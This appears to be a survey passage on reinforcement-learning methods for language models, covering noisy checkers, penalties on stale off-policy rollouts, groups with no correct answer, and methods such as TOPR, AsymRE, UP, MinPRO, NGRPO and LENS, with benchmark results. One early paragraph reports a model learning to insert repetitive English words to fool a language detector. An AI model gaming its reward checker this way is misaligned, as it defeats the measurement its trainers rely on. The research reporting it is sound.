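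Random checker errors do limited damage on average. If the checker rejects a share ρ⁻ of correct answers and accepts a share ρ⁺ of incorrect ones, the expected mean-centred update for a prompt is multiplied by 1 − ρ⁺ − ρ⁻, which shrinks it but keeps its direction. *The Illusion of Diversity* (2026) reports GRPO runs on a 1.5-billion-parameter model with errors added to the checker. Averaged over three runs, accuracy was 48.4 percent without added errors, 47.8 percent when the checker rejected 10 percent of correct answers, and 46.8 percent when it accepted 10 percent of incorrect ones. The formula predicts the same slowdown for both kinds of error, so it doesn't explain why wrongly accepted answers reduced accuracy more.

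Systematic errors also change what the policy learns. *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (2026) tested a checker that rejected every answer in English. A Qwen model learned to answer in Chinese, and an OLMo model learned to insert repetitive English words that fooled the language detector. These errors delayed learning but didn't cause a collapse. But if a checker rejects every answer in a subject area, the policy gets no useful signal there, so training on that area can't make progress.

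Rechecking rejected answers can correct grading errors and takes fairly little extra time. According to Gupta and Joshi, rechecking with TinyV's 1.5-billion-parameter model adds 6 percent to the time per training step and raises accuracy by 2.6 to 2.8 points. NTHR and ResRL should also reduce the penalty on a wrongly rejected answer, because its tokens resemble those of accepted answers. But both methods need at least one accepted answer in the group, so they don't help when the checker rejects every answer.

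## Incorrect answers sampled from an older version of the model

Penalising an incorrect answer sampled from the current policy makes that answer rarer, until it stops appearing in new rollouts and is no longer penalised. An incorrect answer stored from an older policy stays in the batch and can still be penalised, however rarely the current policy would produce it. Rewards and penalties have the same average effect only on fresh rollouts, so with old ones the balance between them affects the final policy.

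### Why large training runs use old rollouts

Answers differ greatly in length, and in a small batch most processors sit idle until the longest answer is finished. Trainers therefore sample a large batch and split it across many updates. In asynchronous systems, some machines generate rollouts continuously while others update the policy. Arnal and colleagues add that a reward can take minutes or hours to arrive when it depends on running code, browsing the web or asking people. A strictly on-policy trainer would wait for each reward and then use each rollout only once.

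Lei, Cheng and Tao (2026), in *Stabilizing Off-policy LLM Optimization with Prefix Importance Ratio*, measured how much training on old rollouts lowers performance. They trained Qwen3-8B-Base with 16 updates per batch and delayed each batch by a set number of rounds. With no delay, the policy was at most 15 updates ahead of its rollouts, and GRPO averaged 57.8 percent on seven mathematics benchmarks. The average was 46.4 percent with a lag of 32 to 47 updates and 47.0 percent with a lag of 64 to 79.

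### Why penalties on old answers don't stop

Suppose a trainer gives correct answers a weight of +1 and incorrect ones −1, and keeps updating on the same rollouts without an importance ratio. Le Roux, Bellemare and colleagues (2025), in *Tapered Off-Policy REINFORCE*, show that these updates maximise

Σ π_old(y) log π(y) over correct answers − Σ π_old(y) log π(y) over incorrect answers

The first sum has a maximum, which the policy reaches by reproducing the old policy's correct answers in their old proportions. The penalty term has no maximum, because log π falls without limit as π approaches zero. The policy can therefore raise the objective indefinitely by making a single incorrect answer less and less probable.

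The update for a single answer shows the same thing. In a softmax policy, a penalty lowers the answer's logit by η(1 − π), where π is the answer's probability. The decrease is 0.9η at a probability of 10 percent and 0.999η at 0.1 percent, so it is largest for answers the policy already rarely gives. With fresh rollouts, the expected decrease is this amount times the chance of sampling the answer, or 0.09η and about 0.001η respectively.

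Old penalties can even make a policy settle on a wrong answer. Suppose the policy gives a correct answer 5 percent probability and two incorrect answers 65 and 30 percent. The trainer penalises only the incorrect answers, always in these initial proportions, with η = 1. The correct answer rises to 15 percent after 11 steps, but by step 20 it is below 1 percent and the second incorrect answer has nearly all the probability. This happens because the trainer keeps penalising the first incorrect answer as if the policy still gave it 65 percent. Most of the probability it loses goes to the second, whose penalty is less than half as large. With fresh rollouts, small steps with the same penalties would have raised the correct answer's probability throughout.

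### TOPR

An importance ratio makes the penalty fade. Let ρ = π(y)/π_old(y) be the ratio for a whole answer. Since ∇log π = ∇π/π, multiplying the penalty by ρ gives

ρ · ∇log π = ∇π / π_old = ∇ρ

The update now lowers the ratio ρ instead of log π, and ρ can't fall below zero. But ρ can become very large, which makes the update noisy. Also, if the policy now gives a correct answer a tenth of its old probability, that answer gets only a tenth of its weight, so its probability recovers slowly.

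Tapered Off-Policy REINFORCE (TOPR), which Le Roux and colleagues published in March 2025, therefore treats the two sides differently:

- a correct answer gets a weight of +1, whatever its ratio
- an incorrect answer gets a weight of −min(ρ, 1)

They derive it from a general rule that keeps the ratio between a lower and an upper limit, with separate limits for each side. For a lower limit a, the quantity that the update changes is

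ρ when ρ is above a, and a · (1 + log(ρ/a)) when ρ is below a

If a is greater than zero, the logarithm comes back, and with it the endless gain from pushing incorrect answers down. The penalty has a bounded objective only when its lower limit is exactly zero. Several familiar methods are special cases:

| Method | Limits, correct answers | Limits, incorrect answers | Bounded objective | Low variance | Fast learning |
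|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers only | 1 to 1 | 0 to 0 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| REINFORCE without a ratio | 1 to 1 | 1 to 1 | No | Yes | Yes |
| Full importance ratio | 0 to ∞ | 0 to ∞ | Yes | No | No |
| Truncated importance ratio | 0 to 1 | 0 to 1 | Yes | Yes | No |
| TOPR | 1 to 1 | 0 to 1 | Yes | Yes | Yes |

In the example with three answers, TOPR's penalty on the first incorrect answer shrinks as that answer's probability approaches zero, and the correct answer ends up with almost all the probability.

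The penalty can fade quickly in long answers, because the ratio for a whole answer is the product of its token ratios. If each of 500 tokens becomes 1 percent less probable, ρ drops to 0.0066 and the penalty almost disappears. TOPR therefore penalises a long incorrect answer only until the policy has moved slightly away from it.

### Results on GSM8K and MATH

Le Roux and colleagues tested TOPR on solutions that were all sampled before training began. They used Llama 3 8B, an instruction-tuned model from Meta, to sample 16 solutions to each of the 7,473 training problems in GSM8K, a set of school word problems, and then trained the model on these solutions in a single pass. REINFORCE without a ratio improved at first and then collapsed, and by the end most of the model's solutions lacked the required phrase before the final answer. PPO made little progress because most of the data soon fell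 outside its clipping range. DPO, which trains on pairs of better and worse answers, did better than both but much worse than TOPR.

Training on the correct solutions alone was stable but reached a substantially lower accuracy than TOPR. TOPR's advantage came mainly from problems on which the model had found few or no correct solutions. On MATH, with 32 solutions per problem, TOPR almost doubled the base model's pass@1. Training an 8-billion-parameter model to check solutions to MATH problems raised its accuracy from 32.6 to 70.9 percent and cut the share of verdicts that a program could not read from 34.2 to 0.9 percent. Penalties thus taught the model to keep to a format, which is easier to learn than avoiding mathematical errors.

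The evidence for capping the ratio at 1 is weaker. An uncapped ratio gave the same accuracy as TOPR in the default setup, where only about a third of the training solutions were incorrect and the trainer limited the size of each gradient. When Le Roux and colleagues raised the incorrect share to 60 percent and loosened the gradient limit a hundredfold, TOPR still improved the model, but the uncapped version made it worse, raising "bad reasonings" from 12 to 31 percent.

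They also varied the balance between the two sides. With rewards of +1 and −1, a baseline b and a share p of correct answers, the share of the total weight that goes to correct answers is

p(1 − b) / [ p(1 − b) + (1 − p)(1 + b) ]

On both GSM8K and MATH, accuracy was highest when 10 to 20 percent of the solutions in each training batch were correct. Whether the full dataset contained 10 or 50 percent correct solutions made little difference on GSM8K. A sampling method based on these results keeps one correct solution per problem and fills the rest of the batch with incorrect ones. Over several rounds of training, it reached 79.6 percent accuracy on GSM8K, compared with 75.4 percent for ordinary sampling. It helped less in the early rounds on MATH, where correct solutions were scarce.

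### AsymRE

Asymmetric REINFORCE (AsymRE), by Arnal and colleagues, uses no importance ratio. It weights each old rollout by r − b, the reward minus a baseline, and relies on the baseline to keep training stable. On fresh rollouts the baseline affects only the noise in the gradient estimate, but on old ones it determines which policy training converges to.

The reason is visible in a softmax policy with one score per answer. Let m be the old policy's mean reward. The expected change in the score of answer y is

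η · [ π_old(y) · (r(y) − b) − (m − b) · π(y) ]

If b is below m, the second term holds back any answer that becomes very probable, and the policy settles at a fixed point. At b = m that term vanishes, and every score moves at a constant speed forever. Above m the term changes sign and favours answers that are already probable. The policy then concentrates on a single answer, which depends on the starting point. This is what happened in the example where penalties made the policy settle on a wrong answer, because penalty-only training with rewards of 1 and 0 has b = 1, while the old mean was 0.05.

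For b below m, Arnal and colleagues prove that the policy converges to

π(y) = max( 0, π_old(y) · (r(y) − b) − τ ) / (m − b)

where τ is whatever number makes the probabilities sum to one. Suppose the old policy gave two correct answers, A and B, 30 and 10 percent and an incorrect answer C 60 percent. With rewards of 1 and 0, m is 0.4. For b = 0.2, the products are 0.24, 0.08 and −0.12. Subtracting τ = 0.06 leaves 0.18 for A and 0.02 for B, and dividing by 0.2 gives 90 and 10 percent. Other baselines give

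| Baseline b | Weight, correct | Weight, incorrect | Final A | Final B | Final C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.2 | +1.2 | +0.2 | 60% | 20% | 20% |
| 0 | +1.0 | 0 | 75% | 25% | 0% |
| 0.1 | +0.9 | −0.1 | 80% | 20% | 0% |
| 0.2 | +0.8 | −0.2 | 90% | 10% | 0% |
| 0.25 | +0.75 | −0.25 | 100% | 0% | 0% |

Heavier penalties remove the wrong answer, but they also remove the less common correct one. In this example, B is gone at b = 0.25, well before the baseline reaches the mean. Arnal and colleagues describe a sudden loss of variety at the mean and saw one in a test with 100 possible actions and a mean reward of 0.54. According to their formula, however, the set of surviving answers shrinks gradually as b approaches m. The abrupt change at the mean is in the second term of the update, which stops restraining the most probable answers and then starts to favour them.

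In the same test, they repeated the procedure 40 times, each time using the policy from the previous round to generate new data. With the baseline b at or above the mean, the policy got stuck on a mediocre action in the first round. Baselines just below the mean, at 0.525 and 0.54, also led to a lower final reward than baselines of 0.5 or less. Very low baselines are safe but slow, because the policy stays close to its old behaviour.

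For language models, the method subtracts the group's mean reward and then adds a small constant to every advantage. In a group with two correct answers out of eight and rewards of +1 and −1, subtracting the mean gives each correct answer an advantage of +1.5 and each incorrect answer −0.5. Adding 0.1 changes these to +1.6 and −0.4. Averaged over all eight answers, the total positive advantage rises from 0.375 to 0.40, and the total negative advantage shrinks in size from 0.375 to 0.30.

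In their table of weighting schemes, Decugis and colleagues list AsymRE as biased towards failures, because their version sets the baseline slightly above the group mean. The original AsymRE sets the baseline below the mean, which favours successes.

Arnal and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on MATH, updating the policy that generated the rollouts only every 250 steps. Raising the baseline tended to improve training accuracy as long as the baseline stayed below the group mean. Once it reached the mean, training and test accuracy collapsed, and they collapsed sooner with higher baselines. In another test on Llama, all seven runs that used the plain group mean as the baseline collapsed, while lowering the baseline by 0.1 made training more stable. With the lowered baseline, both models also learned faster than with GRPO and reached higher test accuracy.

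The theory explains only part of this. For a single prompt, a baseline equal to the mean should leave the policy with one answer of at least average reward, so training accuracy would not fall. Arnal and colleagues attribute the drop to the loss of variety, since one model has to answer many different prompts. Another possible cause is that the scores keep changing, which can damage everything else the network does because its weights are shared.

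### A lower baseline as a pull towards the old policy

Adding a constant δ to every advantage adds δ · ∇log π to the update for every old rollout, correct or not, which trains the model to imitate the old policy. Yao and colleagues therefore interpret AsymRE as ordinary REINFORCE plus a regularisation term that keeps the policy near its data. Le Roux and colleagues had derived the same decomposition, in which a baseline above zero pushes the policy away from the old one. On this view, lowering the baseline helps because it limits how far the policy moves, not because correct answers are more informative than incorrect ones. If all eight answers in a group are wrong, AsymRE gives each one a small positive advantage.

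Cao, Yuan and Xie (2026) prove in *Anatomy of Off-Policy Policy Gradient* that, if the weights apply to whole answers, there are only two ways to make an update on old rollouts leave an optimal policy unchanged. The trainer can use the full importance ratio, which is too noisy for long answers, or include a penalty for moving away from a reference model and choose a suitable baseline, such as the group mean.

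The second option works because it subtracts β · log(π/π_ref) from each answer's reward, where π_ref is the reference model and β sets the strength of the term. This raises an incorrect answer's adjusted reward as the answer becomes less probable. Suppose the reference model gives one correct answer and one incorrect answer, each with a probability of 50 percent, and the rewards are 1 and 0, with β = 0.1. The best policy then gives the incorrect answer 0.0045 percent of the time. Under that policy, both answers have an adjusted reward of 0.93, so subtracting the mean gives each a weight of zero, however often the incorrect one appears in the old data.

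Without the reference penalty, the group mean lacks this property because the trainer keeps penalising old failures even after the policy has stopped producing them. TOPR has the property for one optimal policy, the old policy restricted to its correct answers. For that policy, the incorrect answers have a ratio of zero and the rewards for correct ones cancel out.

Cao and colleagues also connect AsymRE's lower baseline to pessimism, the principle that a learner working from a fixed dataset should assume the worst about anything the data doesn't cover. Their guarantee requires rollouts that cover every policy the trainer might consider if the baseline is the plain group mean, but only the policy one hopes to match if the baseline is lowered. The proof applies to a version of AsymRE with the reference penalty, which the original runs left out, and the baseline shift it prescribes shrinks as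 the data grows. It therefore supports lowering the baseline, but not the particular value of 0.1.

How much weight incorrect answers can safely get depends on whether their penalties fade during training, which is why TOPR and AsymRE give advice that seems opposite. On the scale that Le Roux and colleagues use, mean-centred rewards give correct answers 50 percent of the total weight. AsymRE needs correct answers to have more than 50 percent to remain stable, while TOPR does best when they have 10 to 20 percent. However, the TOPR figure counts each penalty at its full size, before the ratio reduces it. Most of that negative weight disappears as training moves the policy away from the old incorrect answers. AsymRE's penalties never fade, so it has to keep them small from the start.

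### How clipping treats each sign

PPO and GRPO compute a ratio for each token and clip it. The table below shows the effective weights on a token's ∇log π with the usual limits of 0.8 and 1.2. It includes TOPR for comparison, although TOPR's ratio covers the whole answer.

| Method and advantage | ρ = 0.5 | ρ = 1 | ρ = 1.5 | ρ = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO clipping, +1 | +0.5 | +1 | 0 | 0 |
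| PPO clipping, −1 | 0 | −1 | −1.5 | −10 |
| PPO with dual clipping at 3, −1 | 0 | −1 | −1.5 | 0 |
| TOPR, +1 | +1 | +1 | +1 | +1 |
| TOPR, −1 | −0.5 | −1 | −1 | −1 |

PPO clipping keeps training from lowering an incorrect answer's probability indefinitely, because a penalised token stops contributing to the update once its probability has fallen by a fifth. Clipping does not limit the penalty when the probability has risen. If a token's probability was 0.1 percent at sampling and is now 10 percent, the penalty is a hundred times its normal size. Such a gap can arise when other rollouts in the batch reward the same token, or when the rollout software and the training software compute different probabilities for it.

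Dual clipping adds an upper limit c for tokens with a negative advantage. For these tokens, the objective becomes

max( min( ρA, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) · A ), cA )

When ρ exceeds c, the maximum is the constant cA, which has no gradient. Dual clipping therefore prevents a dangerously large update, but that update would have moved the token's probability back towards its old value. Fan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *UP*, instead explain that the clipping keeps the policy from moving further away from the old one.

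CISPO, another variant of GRPO, keeps the correction. It caps the ratio and uses the capped value as a fixed weight, so every token keeps a gradient. In experiments by Lei and colleagues with a cap of 5, CISPO's best checkpoints scored far above GRPO's when trained on old rollouts. However, CISPO's reward eventually dropped abruptly and its entropy exploded, even without an added delay, so capping each token's weight does not guarantee stability.

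### Rules that laboratories use for old failures

*DeepSeek-V3.2* (DeepSeek-AI, 2025) drops an incorrect answer from the update if the policy's probability of producing it has fallen too far since it was sampled. The rule averages log(π_old/π) over the answer's tokens and compares the result with a threshold, so an answer isn't dropped merely because it is long. Correct answers stay in the batch however old they are. The rule resembles TOPR's fading penalty, but it removes the penalty abruptly instead of gradually.

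*INTELLECT-2* (Prime Intellect, 2025), which trained a 32-billion-parameter model asynchronously on machines in many locations, deals with the opposite case. It caps the ratio for tokens with a negative advantage, as dual clipping does. *Soft Adaptive Policy Optimization* (Gao, Zheng and colleagues, 2025), from Alibaba's Qwen team, instead shrinks a token's weight smoothly as its ratio moves away from 1, and slightly faster if the advantage is negative.

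DeepSeek's rule handles incorrect answers that have become improbable, and it complements INTELLECT-2's rule, which handles penalised tokens that have become much more probable.

### UP

Fan and colleagues (July 2026) keep the usual clipping for incorrect answers and remove it for correct ones. Their method, Unbounded Positive Asymmetric Optimization (UP), gives each token in a correct answer the update A · ∇log π with no ratio, as TOPR does. They argue that clipping holds back the tokens a policy most needs to discover, because rare tokens soon reach the upper limit.

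That limit applies only to one batch, though, so clipping slows the discovery of rare tokens but doesn't prevent it. Each batch starts from the new probability, and with a limit of 1.28, a token could rise from 1 percent to about 12 percent in ten batches.

The main test used Qwen3-14B-Base, with 16 updates per batch and DAPO as the baseline. Average accuracy on the 2024 AIME peaked at 51.2 percent with UP and 47.7 percent with DAPO. The share of problems with at least one correct answer among 32 rose less, from 80.5 percent with DAPO to 81.8 percent with UP, so UP mostly made the model more reliable on problems it could already solve. UP also raised the peak score of a 30-billion-parameter model on the same competition from 52.7 to 55.7 percent. On geometry problems with diagrams, it raised a vision-language model's peak score from 59.3 to 62.6 percent.

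Two ablations on the 14-billion-parameter model show where the danger lies:

| Correct answers | Incorrect answers | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| No ratio, no clipping (UP) | Ratio with clipping | Stable |
| Ratio without an upper limit | Ratio with clipping | Unstable after about 80 steps |
| No ratio, no clipping | No ratio, no clipping | Unstable within 25 steps |

The last row differs from UP only in how it treats incorrect answers, so it is the most direct evidence that unlimited penalties on old rollouts destabilise training. Fan and colleagues didn't test a penalty that fades as TOPR's does, so clipping may not be the only remedy. Rewards can also cause a collapse if the ratio multiplies them without limit, as in the second row, where the gradient grew to about 10¹³ times its unit size.

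Fan and colleagues also trained Qwen3-8B on MATH with UP's version of GRPO and eleven other methods, using four updates per batch. Average pass@1 over five benchmarks, in percent, included

| Method | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| RLOO | 55.2 |
| GRPO | 55.8 |
| Weighted-REINFORCE | 57.0 |
| Dr. GRPO | 57.1 |
| CISPO | 59.4 |
| GSPO | 60.2 |
| UP with GRPO | 61.3 |

GSPO, from the Qwen team, clips one length-normalised ratio per answer and applies the same limits to correct and incorrect answers. It came within 1.2 points of UP, and nearly half of that gap comes from UP solving one more of the 40 problems in AMC23. A method can therefore improve on GRPO without treating correct and incorrect answers differently when the rollouts are only slightly old.

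Entropy rose or held steady under UP, Weighted-REINFORCE and one other asymmetric method, and fell under the rest. Weighted-REINFORCE keeps entropy up by giving more weight to penalties, and UP does so by leaving rewards unclipped.

### Training without the old policy's probabilities

Every method with an importance ratio requires the probability that the old policy gave each token when it generated the text. In an asynchronous system, the rollout machines have to send these probabilities along with the text, matched to the right tokens and model version. Small numerical differences between the rollout and training machines can make the ratios wrong. In *ASymPO*, Liu, Yao and colleagues (2026) look for a method that uses only the current policy's probabilities.

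They start from the loss

(1/G) · Σ Aᵢ Sᵢ

where Aᵢ is the mean-centred advantage and Sᵢ is the answer's average surprisal per token, −log π, under the current policy. Old incorrect answers can have a much larger surprisal than correct ones, because training has already pushed them down. In the group with two correct answers out of eight, suppose the rewards are 1 and 0 and every answer starts with S = 0.3. Before the division by G, the correct and incorrect parts of the sum are then 0.45 each. If one incorrect answer's surprisal rises to 3, the incorrect part grows to 1.125, although the advantages still sum to zero.

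Their simpler remedy, SPO, multiplies all negative advantages by 0.2. Their main method, ASymPO (Asymmetric-Scale Policy Optimization), divides each answer's loss by its own current surprisal, S, and treats the divisor as a constant. An incorrect answer with S = 3 then gets a tenth of the penalty of one with S = 0.3.

Their explanation in terms of balanced losses is incomplete, because the gradient drives training and not the value of the loss. The gradient of ASymPO's loss for one answer is

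(Aᵢ/Sᵢ) · ∇Sᵢ = Aᵢ · ∇log Sᵢ

For an incorrect answer, ASymPO raises the logarithm of the surprisal, log S. Raising the surprisal from 5 to 10 now counts only as much as raising it from 1 to 2, which weakens the push on answers that are already improbable. But log S still has no upper limit, so the push never stops. For correct answers, log S falls without limit as the policy becomes certain, which adds an incentive that the original loss lacked. Liu, Yao and colleagues acknowledge that ASymPO doesn't limit how far the policy moves from the one that generated the rollouts.

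They trained three small models asynchronously on 4,000 MATH problems. The loss without any correction collapsed on all three, and so did GPG, an existing method that also does without importance ratios. The other methods remained stable. Average scores over six mathematics benchmarks, in percent, were

| Model | GRPO, k = 1 | SPO, k = 1 | ASymPO, k = 1 | GRPO, k = 8 | SPO, k = 8 | ASymPO, k = 8 |
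|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B-Base | 37.5 | 36.4 | 37.0 | 54.6 | 53.9 | 53.2 |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 30.8 | 29.6 | 31.7 | 46.1 | 45.3 | 49.2 |
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 45.5 | 45.5 | 45.1 | 60.9 | 58.1 | 58.9 |

ASymPO roughly matches GRPO at k = 1 and scores 1.4 to 2.0 points lower at k = 8 on the two Qwen models. Its lead at k = 1 on Llama comes entirely from the 30 problems of the 2024 AIME. ASymPO's benefit is a simpler training system rather than higher accuracy. With SPO, a fixed reduction of the penalties was enough to stabilise a collapsing loss on every model.

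### MinPRO and the comparison with AsymRE

Lei and colleagues trace the instability to the ratio itself and correct both signs in the same way. The exact correction for a token is the product of its own ratio and those of all the tokens before it. GRPO uses only the token's own ratio, so it gives full weight to an ordinary token even if the current policy would almost never have written the text leading up to it. Because the full product is too erratic for long answers, their method, MinPRO (Minimum Prefix Ratio), uses this weight instead:

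token's own ratio × smallest ratio among the earlier tokens

It keeps the result between 0 and 5. If one early token has become five times less probable, every later token with a ratio of 1 gets a weight of 0.2. An old incorrect answer therefore loses most of its penalty as it becomes less probable under the current policy, as with TOPR. An old correct answer that becomes less probable also loses most of its reward.

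On Qwen3-8B-Base with a lag of 64 to 79 updates, average pass@1 over seven mathematics benchmarks, in percent, was

| Method | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| GRPO | 47.0 |
| AsymRE | 47.2 |
| Full product of ratios | 52.7 |
| CISPO | 56.6 |
| Geometric mean of ratios | 57.3 |
| MinPRO | 58.3 |

MinPRO still reached 57.2 percent with a lag of 256 to 271 updates. AsymRE did no better than GRPO, which contradicts Arnal and colleagues' finding that AsymRE had an advantage.

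The two tests differ in how far the policy moved between sampling and update. Arnal and colleagues replaced their sampling policy only every 250 steps, but they used a learning rate of 6 × 10⁻⁸. With Adam, how far the weights can move depends mostly on the learning rate times the number of steps. By that measure, their 250 steps are equivalent to 15 steps at 10⁻⁶, the rate Fan and colleagues used. The policy in AsymRE's original tests may therefore have drifted much less than the number of steps suggests. Lei and colleagues also had to adapt AsymRE to their setup, and a baseline shift that works in one setup may be too small in another.

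MinPRO's result shows that training on very old rollouts can work without favouring correct answers, provided that each token's weight reflects how far the policy has moved from the text before that token. None of these comparisons applies MinPRO's weight only to incorrect answers, so they don't show whether correct answers need it too.

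## Groups in which every answer is incorrect

When all eight answers in a group are incorrect, every reward equals the baseline, so RLOO and GRPO give each answer an advantage of zero. The policy therefore learns nothing from eight attempts at a hard problem. In GRPO, the standard deviation of the rewards is also zero, so trainers add a tiny constant to avoid dividing by zero. Corrections for old rollouts can't help, because they rescale an advantage that is already zero.

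If the policy solves a prompt with probability p, a group of G rollouts has no correct answer with probability (1 − p)^G:

| Solve rate | Group of 8 | Group of 16 | Group of 64 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 92% | 85% | 53% |
| 5% | 66% | 44% | 4% |
| 20% | 17% | 3% | under 0.1% |

Groups in which every answer is incorrect are common. In *Don't Waste Mistakes*, Feng, Jain and colleagues (2025) trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on mathematics using GRPO with groups of 16 answers. Nearly 45 percent of the groups had no correct answer early in training, and about 35 percent still had none at the end.

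### Dynamic sampling in DAPO

In *DAPO*, Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) discard these groups and keep sampling prompts until the batch is full of groups with both correct and incorrect answers. They call this dynamic sampling. They were mainly concerned about groups with only correct answers, which become more common as the policy improves and leave fewer useful prompts in each batch.

Yu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-32B and added their changes to GRPO one at a time. Dynamic sampling came last and raised accuracy on the 2024 AIME from 42 to 50 percent, the largest single gain. It requires more rollouts per step, but they report that total training time hardly changed, because the policy needed fewer steps and generation time depends mostly on the few longest answers.

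Dynamic sampling helps by putting more useful groups in each batch and keeping their number constant. It doesn't give hard prompts more influence. The discarded groups would have contributed nothing to the update, so removing them leaves its average direction almost unchanged. GRPO biases training towards prompts of medium difficulty even without the filter, though *Reinforce-Ada* (2025) criticises the filter for this bias.

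*Reinforce-Ada* draws more rollouts for hard prompts. This can produce a real learning signal, but it can take many rollouts. At a solve rate of 1 percent, the trainer needs 229 for a 90 percent chance of at least one correct answer. *Learning from Hard Prompts* (2026) keeps DAPO's filter and, on hard prompts that pass it, increases the advantage of the rare correct answers, so it also needs at least one correct answer.

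*Comparative Analysis and Parametric Tuning of PPO, GRPO, and DAPO* (2025) found that dynamic sampling did harm. Accuracy peaked around step 75, and after that the run with dynamic sampling improved less than the run without it. DAPO's filter keeps or drops whole groups, so the cause can't be the one the paper gives, that the filter can remove a prompt's correct answers and leave only the worse ones.

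### What a uniform penalty could teach

Instead of discarding an all-incorrect group, a trainer could give each of its answers the same penalty, −c. A rollout receives this penalty only if it is incorrect and the other G − 1 are too. Because the average of ∇log π over all answers is zero, the expected update on fresh rollouts is

c · (1 − p)^(G − 1) · ∇p

On average, the penalty therefore raises the solve rate p, as an ordinary reward does. But ∇p shrinks with p, so the expected update is close to zero when the policy almost never finds the solution, and zero when the true solve rate is zero.

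A single group still changes the policy. With one adjustable score per answer, the change in the score of answer y is

η · c · (π(y) − f(y))

where f(y) is the share of the group that gave answer y. Answers that came up more often than their probability predicts lose, and the others gain, including every answer that did not come up at all.

Suppose a policy gives the wrong answer A 98 percent of the time, another wrong answer B 1 percent and the correct answer C 1 percent. About 85 percent of groups of eight contain only A. With η · c = 1, penalising such a group raises the probability of C from 1.00 to 1.03 percent. In a group with seven A's and one B, however, A appears less often than expected, so the same penalty raises the probability of A from 98.0 to 98.3 percent and lowers that of C to 0.91 percent. Averaged over all groups, the probability of C rises slightly.

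A uniform penalty can therefore help exploration when the policy keeps repeating one wrong approach but sometimes samples a correct one. If the policy has no realistic chance of sampling a correct answer, the penalty only moves probability at random among wrong answers, much as training only on correct samples moves it among the right answers to a solved prompt.

Such random changes may explain why dropping all-incorrect groups helped plain REINFORCE in the tests by Xiong and colleagues. The average gradient isn't misleading on fresh rollouts, even though the random changes suggest that these groups produce misleading gradients.

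A trainer could also use each prompt's average past reward as the baseline, which is similar to one of the alternatives Feng and colleagues list. This average stays at zero until the policy first solves the prompt, so the trainer would penalise an all-incorrect group only if the policy had solved that prompt before.

### NGRPO

Nan, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *NGRPO*, obtain a uniform penalty by adding an imaginary correct answer to every group. The trainer includes its reward in the mean and standard deviation but doesn't train on it. In an all-incorrect group, each real answer then has an advantage of −1/√G, or −0.35 for a group of eight. The extra reward changes the advantages in mixed groups too:

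| Correct out of 8 | GRPO, correct | GRPO, incorrect | NGRPO, correct | NGRPO, incorrect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 0 | – | −0.35 |
| 1 | +2.65 | −0.38 | +1.87 | −0.53 |
| 2 | +1.73 | −0.58 | +1.41 | −0.71 |
| 4 | +1.00 | −1.00 | +0.89 | −1.12 |
| 7 | +0.38 | −2.65 | +0.35 | −2.83 |

With k correct answers in a group, the negative mass is (k + 1)/k times the positive mass. It is twice as large when one answer is correct and 14 percent larger when seven are. NGRPO therefore favours penalties most on hard prompts, as Weighted-REINFORCE does. To keep training stable, Nan and colleagues also clip penalised tokens earlier than rewarded ones, at probability ratios of 0.84 and 1.24 respectively.

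The penalty on all-incorrect groups adds more noise than signal. At a solve rate of 1 percent, adding only this penalty to GRPO makes the expected step about 13 percent longer but the average squared weight 2.5 times as large.

They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on MATH and drew 256 answers to each test problem. Pass@k, in percent, was

| Method | AIME 2025, k = 1 | AIME 2025, k = 256 | AMC23, k = 1 | AMC23, k = 256 | MATH, k = 1 | MATH, k = 256 |
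|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 10.0 | 53.3 | 59.9 | 95.0 | 76.2 | 95.2 |
| DAPO | 10.0 | 53.3 | 59.7 | 97.5 | 76.0 | 95.9 |
| Weighted-REINFORCE | 9.3 | 50.0 | 62.1 | 100.0 | 75.9 | 96.3 |
| NGRPO | 10.9 | 60.0 | 61.7 | 100.0 | 76.7 | 96.5 |

The largest gap, at k = 256 on the AIME, amounts to two problems out of 30 between NGRPO and either GRPO or DAPO.

In the ablation, the all-incorrect groups account for about a quarter of the total gain on the AIME and a third on AMC23. The rest comes from changes that also apply to mixed groups. The scores are areas under the pass@k curve, which summarise accuracy over all values of k. GRPO scored 28.3 on the AIME and 81.0 on AMC23. Adding the imaginary answer and the new clipping limits, but leaving out the all-incorrect groups, raised the scores to 30.5 and 84.4. Including those groups raised them to 31.3 and 86.1.

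Larger penalties gave worse results. With four imaginary answers instead of one, the penalty in an all-incorrect group doubles to 0.71. The AIME score fell to 28.9, almost back to GRPO's level, and the AMC23 score fell to 84.2.

Nan and colleagues also report that a run with fixed weights of +0.1 for correct answers and −1 for incorrect ones collapsed. They conclude that learning from all-incorrect groups seems to require normalised advantages. But NGRPO also gives every answer in such a group the same penalty. That penalty is about a third as large as the fixed one, and NGRPO's reward for a lone correct answer in a group of eight is almost 19 times the fixed +0.1. The size of the penalties relative to the rewards, rather than normalisation, could explain the difference in stability.

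### LENS

A penalty that varies between answers can have an average effect even when no answer is correct. Feng and colleagues derive one from the problem of predicting the verifier's marks. They assume that an ideal policy would divide its probability equally among the correct answers. If there are n of them, each has probability D = 1/n, and π(y)/D can serve as an estimate of the chance that y is correct. Fitting this estimate to the verifier's marks by maximum likelihood gives

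- each correct answer the weight +1
- each incorrect answer the weight −π(y)/(D − π(y))

With a single correct answer, D is 1. The penalty for a wrong answer then grows with its probability, from a weight of −0.11 at 10 percent to −1 at 50 percent.

The method, LENS (Likelihood Estimation with Negative Samples), needs several changes to work on long answers. The probability of a whole text is tiny and depends mainly on its length, so LENS uses the geometric mean of the token probabilities. Nobody knows how many correct texts exist, so LENS sets D to twice the largest of these means in an all-incorrect group. It then divides the penalties by G, subtracts their group mean, and multiplies the result by 0.25.

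Subtracting the mean turns some of the penalties into positive advantages. Suppose that in a group of eight wrong answers, four have a mean token probability of 0.8 and four have 0.6. Their adjusted rewards are −0.125 and −0.075, and after subtracting the mean and multiplying by 0.25, the advantages are −0.006 and +0.006. The update therefore makes the four less confident answers more likely. In all-incorrect groups, LENS acts like an entropy bonus, moving the policy away from its most predictable text whether or not the alternatives are any closer to a solution.

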